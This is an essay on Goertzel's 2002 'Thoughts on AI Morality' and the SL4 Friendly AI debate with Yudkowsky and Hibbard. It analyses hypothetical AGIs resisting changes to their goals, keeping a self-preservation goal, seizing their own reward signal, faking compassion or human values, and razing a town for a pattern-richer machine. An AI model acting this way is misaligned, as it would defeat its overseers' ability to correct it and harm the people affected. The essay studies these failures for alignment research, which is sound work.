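# Ben Goertzel's "Thoughts on AI Morality" (2002) and the Friendly AI debate on the SL4 mailing list

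## The SL4 mailing list and ideas about AGI morality in 2002

"Thoughts on AI Morality" is an essay that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published in May 2002 in *Dynamical Psychology*, his own online journal. It is about programs, not yet built by anyone, that would have general intelligence at or above the human level and could rewrite their own code. Goertzel (2002) asked which moral systems were likely to survive over time among such programs, and how people could build them to act on a moral system their builders find desirable. He proposed putting very abstract values at the top of a program's value system and teaching it kindness to humans as a lower-level value. He offered this as an alternative to Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to make benefit to humans the single top goal. The two had been discussing the problem since 2000, on the SL4 mailing list and sometimes in person.

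When Goertzel wrote "Thoughts on AI Morality", his team was building an AI system called Novamente. He had been a professor of mathematics, psychology and computer science before he co-founded the start-up Webmind Inc. Goertzel recalled in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001) that the company aimed to create and sell the world's first truly intelligent computer program, and to pay its bills in the meantime with software that predicted the financial markets. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. That June, in an SL4 post titled *Cognitive Bioscience* (2001), he laid out a plan for a gene-data company and suggested that even small donations to a "Real AI Institute" would help. According to his CV of May 2021, Goertzel was chief executive and chief scientist of Novamente LLC from 2001 to 2011.

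Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that started in July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) uses "Friendly AI" to mean AI that makes plans in the real world and benefits humans without harming them, however far its intelligence exceeds theirs. In his design, the AI pursues only Friendliness for its own sake, and everything else, including its own survival, as a means to Friendliness. Programmers teach it what Friendliness involves. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected such safeguards to fail in the long run.

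SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", a level on a scale of Yudkowsky's. He explained in an October 2000 post that the scale was meant to measure which future technologies a person could take in stride. Someone at level two could already think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email to 6 February 2000 and gives the list's subjects as transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks. The list had moderators, and Yudkowsky, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), described it as a "topic focus" list that preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. That preference probably helps explain why Goertzel spent so little of his essay arguing that human-level AI was coming.

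The list's subscribers had varied backgrounds. Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, read it. In March 2000 a subscriber forwarded a newspaper report on Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies might bring something like human extinction within two generations. Greg A, writing as the head of a technology company, replied in *Re: washington post article* (2000). He proposed "social automation" as a remedy and gave a voicemail service as a working example. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, some of the first users of that community blog came from SL4.

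### Goertzel's assumptions about AGI

The AI programs of 2002 each worked in a narrow domain and people operated them, so if a program did something immoral, a human was to blame. Goertzel expected this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human intelligence and probably pass it. An AGI could study and alter its own program, a process called self-modification. A seed AI is an AGI that modifies itself to become more intelligent, and each gain helps it make the next. If the gains compound fast enough, the result is a hard takeoff, a very quick rise from roughly the human level to far above it. The Singularity is a broader notion, the point at which technology changes too fast for an individual human mind to follow, even in outline.

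Goertzel called the hard takeoff plausible, but no more than that. He wrote that nobody could estimate the exponent of the growth curve and that self-improvement might run into unforeseen limits. Believers in a hard takeoff disagreed enormously about its speed, with some guessing minutes or hours and others years. Goertzel estimated that the Singularity would arrive somewhere around 2040–2060, based on extrapolated curves of technological progress.

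He himself raised the objection that the inertia of human institutions might flatten the curves. He replied that human inertia stops mattering once AGIs make most of the discoveries. But inertia could still slow the human research needed to produce the first AGI, so the dates are less certain than his reply suggests.

How much trouble an AGI's morality causes depends, in his account, on how people arrive at the AGI. He considered three routes.

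The first approach is to copy a human brain in software. Giving the AI human values is then "fairly easy", because the copy already has them, though they may drift later. But it would also inherit human vices. Goertzel imagined a digital creature with human aggression and selfishness and direct mental control over the world's weapons.

A second route is to evolve intelligence from simpler artificial organisms. Natural selection made humans selfish, because those who valued themselves more tended to survive, and the same process might make any evolved mind selfish. Goertzel suggested that a human or a simple AGI might prevent this by choosing which organisms reproduce and favouring the compassionate ones. He thought the science of the day could neither confirm nor refute that this would still produce complex intelligence.

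The third route is engineering, which Goertzel was pursuing himself. He admitted that his interest in it was partly selfish, but he also expected it to succeed sooner than the other two. An engineered mind inherits no values, so its builders have to supply them. Human cultures share one biology and still disagree widely about morals, so Goertzel thought it foolish to expect a machine built on quite different principles to arrive at modern Western rules on its own. He also didn't think programmers could simply type the rules in, because a complex, self-organising system might delete them or reinterpret their terms, and a system that rewrites itself might remove them in the process. Most of the essay, and nearly all of the dispute with Yudkowsky, is about engineered minds.

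Goertzel said repeatedly that he was guessing. Near the start he called all of the ideas "highly speculative and hypothetical". Whether a system that had revised itself many times would keep its original values was, he wrote, "anybody's guess". At the end he repeated the caveat, apologising for becoming tiresome, and added that definitive claims about the right route to a moral AGI would be out of place until there were moderately intelligent AGIs to experiment with. This last remark was modest, but it also expressed a view about method that Yudkowsky did not share, that experiments must come before firm theory.

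### The exchange from 2000 to 2003

Goertzel had been much less worried at first. On 1 October 2000 he told SL4 that he had no "big" concerns about AI turning evil from motives of its own, and that he was more concerned about evil humans using AI. Atkins, in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000), copied the post to another list the next day, along with a long extract from a book that Goertzel was about to publish. The extract deals with communities of "Webminds", the AI programs his company was then developing. Programmers could make a Webmind compassionate by making its happiness rise when it sensed that those around it were happy. Goertzel wrote that simulations supported his intuition that such compassion makes the whole community more intelligent, though nobody had yet built a large network of these programs.

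Goertzel also saw how a community of compassionate Webminds could fail. A single selfish Webmind would have an advantage and could "make itself king", and others would then copy its strategy. No central authority could police the internet, so the compassionate programs would have to shun the selfish ones. They would first have to recognise them, though, and selfish programs would learn to fake the signs of compassion.

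In this early text, Goertzel hoped that Webminds able to rewrite their own code would adapt faster than humans can and so avoid some human stupidity. By 2002 he treated this ability as the main threat to a machine's initial values. He credited many of the ideas in his 2002 essay to discussions on SL4, so those discussions may well have changed his mind.

On 24 October 2000 Yudkowsky, in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (2000), reported that he and Goertzel had traded comments on Friendly AI on SL4. They were putting off a fuller discussion until each had read the other's design documents. Goertzel, he said, seemed to be picturing an AI that grows smarter slowly and still works within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was likelier, or at least that it made sense to design for one. The main exchanges followed in 2002:

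- **8 March.** Yudkowsky had asked for an account of Novamente's goal system. Goertzel, in *Novamente goal system* (2002), said this was too hard to write in isolation and posted a section on Friendly AI that he had just drafted for a book. In it he doubted that an AI's notion of Friendliness would stay fixed while the AI kept modifying itself.
- **3 May.** Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather, where chaos had defeated arguments from intuition, and suspected that the real study of their stability would have to wait for AIs of about chimpanzee intelligence. Yudkowsky, in *Re: supergoal stability* (2002), replied that people who see a self-improving mind as drifting at random will overlook the forces that make it more than that.
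- **6 May.** In his first response to the essay, Yudkowsky, in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* (2002), picked out the placing of abstract values at the top as the new idea, and disagreed with it.
- **15 June.** The two differed over the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel thought that Kurzweil wanted to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), thought that he only wanted to predict it.
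- **23 June.** In a thread on seed AI they argued over whether a young AI would understand human language or its own source code first. Goertzel, in *RE: Seed AI* (2002), bet on language, because programming takes harder reasoning. Yudkowsky bet on code, which an AI can experiment with directly.

The argument later carried over to a second mailing list, devoted to AGI.

The disagreement was friendly. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Goertzel, who called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". In his own essay, he thanked Yudkowsky and Peter Voss, with whom he had also discussed the subject in person, and remarked that respectful disagreement can be more stimulating than agreement. In the June thread, he told Yudkowsky that his approach was very unlikely to produce a seed AI in the foreseeable future, but added that he would be "very happy to be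 proved wrong!!"

### Bill Hibbard's proposal and critique

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had already published a third proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and wanted them to love people. He rejected the approach of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots obey three built-in laws. Hibbard wrote that laws are always ambiguous, and he did not like the thought of a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes.

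Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recognition into more powerful machines as innate emotions, which would reinforce behaviour that led to human happiness and discourage behaviour that led to unhappiness. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and these predictions would count as rewards too. Hibbard warned against reducing this to average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wanted machines to value each person, as a mother values each of her children.

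Hibbard wanted machines to have no values that served their own interests. In his 2002 paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he allowed one exception. A machine might come to look after itself in order to serve humans better, and this would be safe because its self-interest would derive from serving them. Yudkowsky's AI looks after itself for the same reason. Hibbard and Goertzel both distrusted fixed rules and relied on reward, but they disagreed about how hard it is to recognise happiness. Hibbard thought simple machines could learn to do it without much difficulty, while Goertzel thought the concept was too subtle to wire in and expected an AGI to need its own experience before it could grasp it.

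Yudkowsky attacked the plan on SL4 on 29 May 2003. He argued that a machine designed to seek happy faces and happy voices could achieve its goal with a euphoria drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that it would seem to work properly until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard quoted the message the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) and replied that an intelligent machine uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. He was still optimistic in 2012, when he argued in *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* that humans learn what the people close to them value, so much more intelligent machines should be able to do the same. They probably would, but in the 2001 plan the innate emotions come from the simple machines, and a later machine's better understanding of people would not by itself change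 what rewards it. A more accurate recogniser might rule out the mannequins but not the drug, since drugged people really do smile.

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to both SL4 and the AGI list. His main objection was that the Singularity Institute neglected politics. He argued that rich corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them their own values, profit for corporations and power for governments, unless a public movement forced regulation on the owners. He also complained that the guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "good" and "mistaken", that an AI could work out what Friendliness meant only after it had become superintelligent, and that the theory relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence.

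Yudkowsky replied within a day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He conceded a good deal on the theory, calling *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and agreeing that it was alarming not to have the full specification, but he conceded nothing on politics. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger was someone doing it by accident, so people who struggled over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the same guidelines themselves.

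He traced the disagreement to six assumptions that he saw behind Hibbard's politics, all of which he rejected. Among them were that officials could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe, and that AI would enter society gradually, with no seed AI and no hard takeoff. When Goertzel joined the discussion, he also suggested that a key difference between the two sides was how quickly they expected the Singularity to develop.

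## Goertzel's proposal: abstract values at the top, kindness to humans taught below

In his essay, Goertzel asked which values would last and how to build in the ones we want. The questions are connected because there is little point in giving a machine values that it will soon discard. So he looked for values that he liked and that seemed likely to last.

Goertzel admitted that his preferences were personal. He wanted AGIs to value humans, and did not want an Earth full of machines that felt about people as most people feel about cows and sheep, let alone "instances of Microsoft Word". But he found it hard to say why an AGI intelligent enough to create minds like ours with hardly any effort should value us in particular. He thought an AGI with his values would be a positive force in the universe, but added that by "positive" he meant in accordance with his own value system.

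### Basic and derived values

Goertzel distinguished basic values, the few general values at the top of a value system, from derived values, the particular rules that follow from them. His main example of a basic value is "value human life", which he thought nearly all humans share. People derive "Thou shalt not kill" from it, and some derive "Abortion is wrong". The rules they derive can also conflict. When he wrote, most Americans accepted capital punishment, while people in many other nations considered it barbaric. He took the strength of feeling on both sides as a sign of how deeply humans hold the underlying value.

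Derived values can change quickly. Americans in 2002 had roughly the same biology as Americans 150 years earlier, but they judged a woman's adultery much less harshly, a change Goertzel connected with women's greater power in society. Because of such variation, he expected that no AGI would arrive at our rules on its own.

Goertzel called the division between basic and derived values an approximation, since basic values also get some of their strength from derived ones. A value that is basic for one species may be derived for another. An AGI might have "value life" as a basic value and treat "value human life" as one rule among many, about as important to it as "value cows" is to people. Protection for humans would then depend on a derived value, the kind that varies most.

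### The dual network

The dual network is a model of mind that Goertzel developed in books during the 1990s. It combines a hierarchy, in which a general concept such as "animal" stands above "dog" and "cat", with a web of mutual links among the same elements. Control roughly follows the hierarchy, so the part of a mind that deals with a general concept has a good deal of control over the parts that deal with the concepts below it. A value system is one region of this network, with the basic values near its top.

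His argument against putting Friendliness at the top has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Minds tend to take the form of a dual network. He thought this fairly clear for humans. For AGIs he called it a conjecture, though a "highly plausible" one.
2. In a dual network, the more abstract elements generally sit higher and control those below. This is part of the model, so it is as uncertain as the model.
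3. Self-modification will pull an AGI's value system into this form. He believed that the dual network is an attractor, meaning a form that many complex systems settle into from different starting points. This is also conjecture.
4. Friendliness to humans is a concrete value, and Yudkowsky's design puts it above more abstract ones.
5. Self-modification will therefore overturn a value system with Friendliness at the top, while one with abstract values at the top has a better chance of lasting.

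Goertzel acknowledged that the dual network was "merely an hypothesis", which he had pieced together intuitively from several disciplines. He claimed only that his objections were at least as well founded as Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky rejected the link between abstraction and control because he thought goals mostly concern moderately abstract categories.

Goertzel also objected that concern for humans in particular would be unnatural to a mind very unlike a human one. This may be true, but it counts against his own plan too, because he wanted to teach the same concern lower in the hierarchy, and a value that doesn't suit a mind is at risk at any level.

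Even if all four premises are true, they describe the structure of a value system but little of its content. An AGI could swap one abstract value for another and still have a working dual network. Goertzel therefore needed a further assumption, which he offered as an intuition, that more general values are more likely to survive. Human history gives this some support, since he could argue that the ancient Greeks shared our basic values in a broad sense. But they interpreted those values very differently, so knowing that a basic value will survive doesn't help much in predicting how anyone will be treated.

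### Easy and Hard values

Goertzel sorted the values he wanted an AGI to have by how easily he thought programmers could build them in. They included these:

| Easy values | Hard values |
|---|---|
| Create new patterns | Preserve life |
| Know a diverse set of patterns | Make other intelligent or living systems happy |
| Preserve old patterns that have been of value | Value human happiness and existence |
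| Keep itself healthy | |

A value is Easy if a program can work out mathematically how far a situation satisfies it. Goertzel (2002) had defined "pattern" precisely enough for this two months earlier, in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*. A process P is a pattern in a thing X if P produces X, at least roughly, and is simpler than X. For example, the instruction "alternate black and white squares, eight by eight" is a pattern in a picture of a chessboard because it produces the picture and is much shorter than a list of every dot. Each pattern has a degree between 0 and 1, which depends on how simple P is and how closely it reproduces X.

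A program could in principle count the new patterns it has made, once someone has chosen how to measure simplicity and similarity. But even the Easy values weren't ready to code. Goertzel admitted that a formal version involved "a number of arbitrary decisions" and that nobody had yet done any calculations or proofs with it.

Goertzel expected the Easy values to drift least during self-modification, the Hard values to drift more, and narrow rules such as "abortion is wrong" to drift most. He called Friendliness a Hard value in one place and a narrower rule in another.

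A bigger problem with the ranking is that it wrongly equates "easy to define mathematically" with "abstract". The system's own health is on the Easy list because a program can measure it, but Goertzel wrote that health is not a very abstract notion. "Life" is hard to define and seems more abstract than "don't run out of memory". His argument for stability depends on abstraction, so being easy to code is not by itself a reason to expect a value to last.

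### How Novamente would acquire its values

Goertzel's Novamente system contained an object called the PleasureNode, roughly equivalent to the brain signals that produce pleasure. The system's simplest goal was to increase the node's "satisfaction". This goal leads to complicated behaviour, because what brings the most pleasure now may not bring the most over a long period. To do well in the long run, the system has to invent many subgoals, some with no obvious connection to pleasure.

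For the Easy values, the programmers would wire the node directly. Its satisfaction would rise when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of them, or preserved old ones that had been valuable to it.

They couldn't do the same for the Hard values. An instruction to feel pleasure when nearby humans are happy is useless in a system that can't recognise a happy human, and a young Novamente would have no concept of happiness or of life. Humans can recognise happiness in others because they are born with a lot of perceptual circuitry, including circuits for recognising faces. Goertzel thought it conceivable that somebody would build an AGI with a ready-made stock of concepts, but he gave the approach a very low chance of success.

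The programmers could instead wait until the system had formed its own concept of human happiness and then link that concept to the PleasureNode. But Novamente would store the concept across many nodes and links, and in the patterns of activity they produce, so it would be hard to find, and attaching something to it might change it. Goertzel also suspected that later self-modification would undo this kind of tinkering.

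That left training, which Goertzel preferred. Teachers would directly raise the system's pleasure when it was around living things or happy people. After enough repetitions, the system should come to value them. He would teach "be good to humans" in the same way, but he wanted to spend at least as much effort on broader lessons, such as "life is valuable".

The system would also need good vision and hearing to recognise human happiness, and Novamente had neither. Goertzel put that work off for at least a couple of years, considering it a smaller problem than the others his team faced. Yet he also warned that an AGI could reach superhuman intelligence without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy, and that it might care only about mathematics, weather data and other AGIs.

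Even with better sensors, the system might learn the wrong thing from its training. The teachers reward it when happy people are present, which could teach it to value people or to value whatever makes the teachers raise its pleasure. It would behave much the same either way until it could reach the PleasureNode itself, which a system that rewrites its own code can do.

### Self-preservation

Goertzel was unsure whether self-preservation belonged among the basic values. An engineered mind has no evolved selfishness, and one that valued creativity and kindness could come to value itself for being creative and kind. Self-preservation would then be a derived value, as it is in Yudkowsky's design.

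In practice, however, Goertzel's team found that its early prototypes needed the goal of keeping themselves healthy. A young system has to know from the start that using up all its memory is bad, and can't be left to work this out from the good of the universe. He suggested that programmers might remove the goal once the system had matured, but left the question to later experience. If Easy values are the most likely to last, this one may be hard to remove, and it would be worrying if programmers accidentally built a capable AGI with a strong interest in its own survival.

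### A town and a richer pattern

Suppose an AGI has grown far beyond human control with all its Easy values intact. It must decide whether to leave a town of 20,000 people alone or use the town's land and materials to build a machine that would produce new patterns much faster.

Valuing new patterns favours the machine. Diversity is a reason to keep the town only while the town can add to what the AGI already knows, and a thorough recording might capture most of that. The recording might also satisfy the value of preserving old patterns, since Novamente's PleasureNode would respond to patterns that had been valuable to the system, regardless of what they meant to the residents. The AGI's health is not at stake. The town could therefore disappear even if none of the Easy values drifted.

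Only the Hard values clearly favour the residents. Goertzel called compassion the key to having future AGIs treat humans well, and described it as the feature of mind that makes us feel indirectly what others feel. An AGI with compassion would generally want people to be happy, so it would have a reason to leave the town alone. But it would also want other AGIs, cows and ants to be happy, and if the new machine could house a million contented minds, compassion might even be a reason to build it.

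Compassion also has to survive. Goertzel thought the Hard values had "at least a prayer of survival" if they sat in a robust dual network with the right basic values above them. He conceded that an AGI 10,000 times smarter than humans might throw out its basic values along with "all that Friendly-to-humans nonsense". His defence, which depends on the dual network argument, was that a value system with Friendliness at the top would be overturned anyway, so a small chance was better than none.

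Philip Sutton, of the Melbourne organisation Green Innovations, liked the idea of putting general values at the top but thought Goertzel had given up on hard-wiring too soon. He argued that people should find a way to wire in any value that is general and highly important, and shouldn't launch AGIs until they have. He suggested giving the system an abstract concept of life or happiness and built-in help in recognising the first examples. Training and its own experience would then add many more. He also thought it could be worth wiring in specific rules that the AGI would later delete, because they would shape its early learning and some of the effects might last after the rules were gone.

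Sutton's first suggestion doesn't fully solve Goertzel's problem, since somebody still has to build the recogniser and connect it to the right concept. But his condition for launching applies even if nobody can solve that problem. Sutton would wait until the critical values could be wired in, while Goertzel planned to go ahead with training and hope that it worked.

### Joy, growth and choice

Two years later Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, cut the list to three values: happiness, growth and choice. Happiness alone, he thought, might lead to a universe that was one endless wave of bliss, with no minds or lives of the kind we know. So he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. But humans are far from maximally happy, and he saw that a universe run for joy and growth would probably not keep them. It would allow an AGI to painlessly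 annihilate "unhappy or insufficiently productive minds" and replace them with better ones. He added choice to discourage this.

This is very close to the problem of the town, and valuing choice does help. The residents' wish to stay now counts for something in itself, but it isn't a veto. Where two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe, so an AGI that wanted the land might well win. He considered putting choice first, but objected that minds could then play video games for ever and never grow. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to keep living on Earth as they do now.

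Compassion was no longer on the list. Goertzel thought that only a moderate level of it would follow from the other three values, because being good to others usually gets them to contribute to joy and growth. That reasoning seems right for minds that need each other, but a superhuman AGI may not need much from us.

Sutton read a draft and noted that it left out preserving what already exists. Goertzel named this value "Nostalgia" and replied that it wasn't very important to him. He wrote that the universe was probably big enough for both preservation and growth, but that he would choose growth if it ever filled up. In 2002 he had included preserving valuable old patterns among the Easy values.

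He also now wanted to build the values into the many small processes inside Novamente as well as its top-level goals. The process that forms new concepts, for instance, could earn a reward for concepts that contained new patterns or tended to make the system happy. This might make the values harder to remove, since there would be no single place to delete them from. But he thought it would work only for abstract values, and found it "almost absurd" to imagine building "Be nice to humans" into a system's logic in this way.

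By 2012 he had moved some way towards Yudkowsky. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) described a Friendly AI as one that promotes human joy and growth and respects human choice. They recommended giving an AGI explicit, fairly stable top goals that were friendly to humans, and letting it derive its own subgoals from them. They proposed embedding each top goal in a network of related concepts to make it harder to remove. They aimed to improve the odds that an AGI would be friendly, which they did not think anyone could guarantee.

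Goertzel and Pitt were working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that was still far from this. It controlled characters in a virtual world, and the characters' goals included keeping up their energy and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt said they had not chosen these goals specifically to promote friendliness.

In 2015 Goertzel published a longer list of possible top-level goals for OpenCog on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). It began with joy, growth and choice, and brought back the preservation of patterns under the name "continuity". It also included novelty, self-preservation, human pleasure and fulfilment, and how pleased people were with the AGI. Human happiness was now a top-level goal alongside the abstract values. How well that goal protected anyone would depend on its weight relative to growth, which he did not specify.

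He had also become less attached to mathematical definitions. He thought a formula might suit novelty, but that ordinary language was better for most goals because human values, like ordinary language, are ambiguous. Even with a formula, a system that couldn't calculate novelty exactly would use approximations, and bad ones might lead it to believe it was finding novelty when it wasn't. He was also willing to let the system change its top-level goals, since a highly advanced mind stuck with the goals of much simpler minds might develop a contorted psychology.

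### The two theses

Goertzel also came to put less weight on which values survive and more on how an AGI grows up. In another 2015 essay for the IEET, he proposed a Value Learning Thesis and a Value Evolution Thesis, partly in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means. In the journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel (2016) claimed that his theses were more solid than Bostrom's, though "far from definitively proven".

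The Value Learning Thesis concerns an AGI that grows from below human intelligence to the human level while people teach it human values consistently and thoroughly, through real interactions. The AGI has little computing power beyond what it needs for its teachers' requests. In an essay for the IEET, Goertzel concludes that such a system will very probably come to hold human values sincerely. Human values are complicated, so faking them would require keeping up an elaborate web of lies, and a system short of resources would find it easier to be sincere.

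This is a reasonable argument against one kind of failure as long as resources stay scarce, but it is weaker once an AGI becomes superhuman and has plenty to spare. It also considers only sincerity and fakery. A system could sincerely learn something slightly different from what its teachers meant, and nobody would notice if the difference never came up in training.

The Value Evolution Thesis concerns AGIs that have reached human level. Suppose such an AGI holds human values, accepts that a mind can stay the same mind when it moves from a brain to a computer, and improves itself carefully, studying each change beforehand and reversing obvious mistakes. According to the thesis, the range of minds it might eventually become, and the probability of each, will closely resemble the range for a population of humans who share its values and upgrade their own brains with the same care. Both start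 with the same values and see themselves as the same kind of being, so they should make similar changes. The IEET essay also considers chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow into huge ones. Goertzel replied that chaos would scatter the humans' futures as widely as the AGIs', so the two ranges could still match.

Goertzel's proposal doesn't preserve present human values, and he didn't intend it to. He expected both groups to end up with values radically different from ours, just as ours differ from those of people 2,000 years ago, and called this "an unusual kind of 'human-friendliness'". An AGI that replaced the town with something richer in pattern would fit the thesis if upgraded humans would eventually do the same.

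Goertzel still suspected that nearly all superintelligent minds would converge on something like joy, growth and choice, but this no longer reassured him much. He wrote in the IEET essay that values that abstract probably cover many specific value systems "that would be abhorrent to us".

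## Yudkowsky's Friendliness goal and the dispute over what keeps goals stable

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky called Friendliness the AI's only supergoal. Anything the AI wants as a means to Friendliness is a subgoal, including staying in operation and becoming more intelligent. If the AI stopped expecting these subgoals to serve Friendliness, it would have no reason to pursue them.

### Friendliness as the only supergoal

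Suppose an AI fulfils its users' requests because it is 98% confident that doing so is Friendly, and then a user asks for something harmful. Yudkowsky's example was a request from Saddam Hussein. A helpful person might have to suppress a wish to oblige, but the AI would have no such wish, because it values fulfilling a request only if doing so leads to Friendliness.

Yudkowsky expected that programmers who wanted an AI to spend most of its time improving itself would be tempted to take a shortcut and make self-improvement a second supergoal. He thought they should instead ask themselves why they wanted this and give the AI their reason, which is that a more capable AI could help people more. When a young AI couldn't see the point of a behaviour, the programmers could tell it that the behaviour led to Friendliness. This partly answers Goertzel's practical problem with Novamente, whose prototypes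 needed a separate goal of staying healthy. Programmers could tell the system that running out of memory was bad for Friendliness, provided it was advanced enough to use the information.

The AI would treat its programmers' statements about Friendliness as evidence. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI starts out 90% sure that an action is Friendly. If the programmers say that it isn't, the AI becomes 99.9% sure that they are right. If they say nothing, its confidence in the action rises to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones. He noted that this increase was unintended. It could be a problem if the programmers were silent because they hadn't noticed the action.

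### Why a plain goal system would be too stable

An AI deciding whether to rewrite itself can judge the change only by its current goals. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with three supergoals whose programmer wants to remove one. If the AI agrees, its future self will pursue only two. That outcome is worse by the AI's current goals, which include all three, so it refuses. Similarly, a mother would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her children, even if she knew she would be happier afterwards.

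This is an advantage if the goals are right, but the AI would protect its makers' mistakes just as firmly. On 12 December 2002 Yudkowsky raised this problem with Hibbard, who wanted human happiness to reinforce a machine's behaviour. A simple machine of this kind contains parts that change its goals in response to rewards. Once it could modify itself, it would delete these parts because they threatened its current goals. Yudkowsky wrote that such a system "flash-freezes itself". If its teachers had taught it to value smiles and planned to correct this later, they would be too late.

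Hibbard suspected that Yudkowsky was picturing a crude learner with no model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed a full model. This seems right, since a machine with a good model would be better at foreseeing and preventing changes to its goals.

Yudkowsky's remedy in *Creating Friendly AI* was "external reference semantics". The AI's supergoal refers to something outside the AI, and its current description of Friendliness is only a hypothesis about that thing. In his example, a possible future has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, so the future has an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI has a reason to let people correct it, because their corrections can help it find out what the description has missed.

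He thought two other designs would fail. An AI that tries to satisfy whatever it has stored under the name "Friendliness" can replace the stored goal with one that is easier to satisfy. An AI that tries to satisfy its present description of Friendliness won't do this, but it will resist improvements to that description.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an AI whose programmer tells it to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and when he objects, it sees no reason to change its goal. A better version accepts the correction, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. The best version checks before acting, because a ten-second delay does little harm if the AI is right and could prevent a catastrophe if it is wrong.

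Yudkowsky didn't think it was enough to attach probabilities to goals. If the AI cared about whichever events raised those probabilities, it would try to cause those events. Relying on the programmers was also circular, since the AI would believe that they understood Friendliness mainly because they had told it so. He called this circularity "both irreducible and real", though not fatal. The AI therefore needs to understand Friendliness fairly well from the start, and to keep that understanding as it changes.

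### Goertzel's argument for drift

Goertzel doubted that it would. In his post of 8 March 2002, he first showed how Novamente could imitate Yudkowsky's design. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals, but it could have a goal called MaximizeFriendliness. The programmers would keep this goal highly active and encourage the system to link its other goals to MaximizeFriendliness, so that the system came to treat them as subgoals.

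Goertzel then supposed that the system modified itself to stay Friendly and made a small mistake that left it slightly worse at judging what was Friendly. It would use this worse judgement to choose its next modification, which might make its judgement worse still. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point. He added that the system's notion of Friendliness might also drift through successful modifications.

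One might try to prevent this with a second goal, never to let the concept of Friendliness change much. Goertzel thought this would be very hard to ensure, because a concept gets its meaning from its relations to everything else in the mind. For example, an AI might keep the rule that people should be free to choose, but come to think that a choice is free only if the chooser understands all its consequences. The same rule would then protect hardly any human decisions.

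The only solution might be continued contact with friendly humans. People who often talk to each other tend to keep the same definitions of concepts, and Goertzel hoped that an AI living among people would too. He admitted that this might not work, because an AI much more intelligent than its companions might change their idea of friendliness until it matched its own.

### Weather and choice

On 3 May, when Goertzel compared goal systems to weather, Yudkowsky questioned whether a "complex nonlinear dynamical system" was the right way to look at a Friendly AI. A Friendly AI is a mind that makes choices, and he didn't think builders could take such a mind for granted, since they would have to create whatever made it choose well. The best analogy he could offer was working out one's personal philosophy, but he warned that anyone building the AI would have to do without analogies.

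Yudkowsky was right that a mind can correct its course in a way that a storm can't, but his reply doesn't show that anyone could predict a mind's deliberate choices. Chaos is different from random drift. Weather follows fixed physical laws, yet it is hard to predict because tiny differences grow into large ones, and the same could be true of those choices.

Goertzel's comparison also proves less than he needed. Nobody can forecast the exact temperature in Chicago on a July day ten years from now, but it won't be forty below zero. Similarly, a Friendly AI could be unpredictable in detail and still always treat people well.

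### Categories and goals

Yudkowsky replied to the essay three days later, on 6 May. Goertzel had argued that abstract values belong at the top of a mind because abstract concepts generally control the more concrete ones below them. Yudkowsky thought this confused the order of categories with the order of events that goals follow.

Buying a chair shows the difference. "Furniture" is a more abstract category than "chair", and "kitchen chair" is a more concrete one. People usually buy a chair to sit on, not to own furniture, and they drive to the shop to buy it. Driving to the shop is a subgoal of buying a chair, but it isn't a kind of chair.

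Yudkowsky added that goals tend to involve basic-level categories, such as "chair", which are neither very abstract nor very concrete. People can easily picture a chair, and they sit on nearly all chairs in the same way, but they find it hard to picture furniture in general or to say what one does with it. He thought much of Friendliness was at this level for humans, and that an AI could develop a mind for which this was also true.

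Even if the central concepts proved very abstract, he saw no great difficulty in keeping them stable. They would need links to concrete things that the AI could perceive and act on, as well as feedback from experience, which could be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

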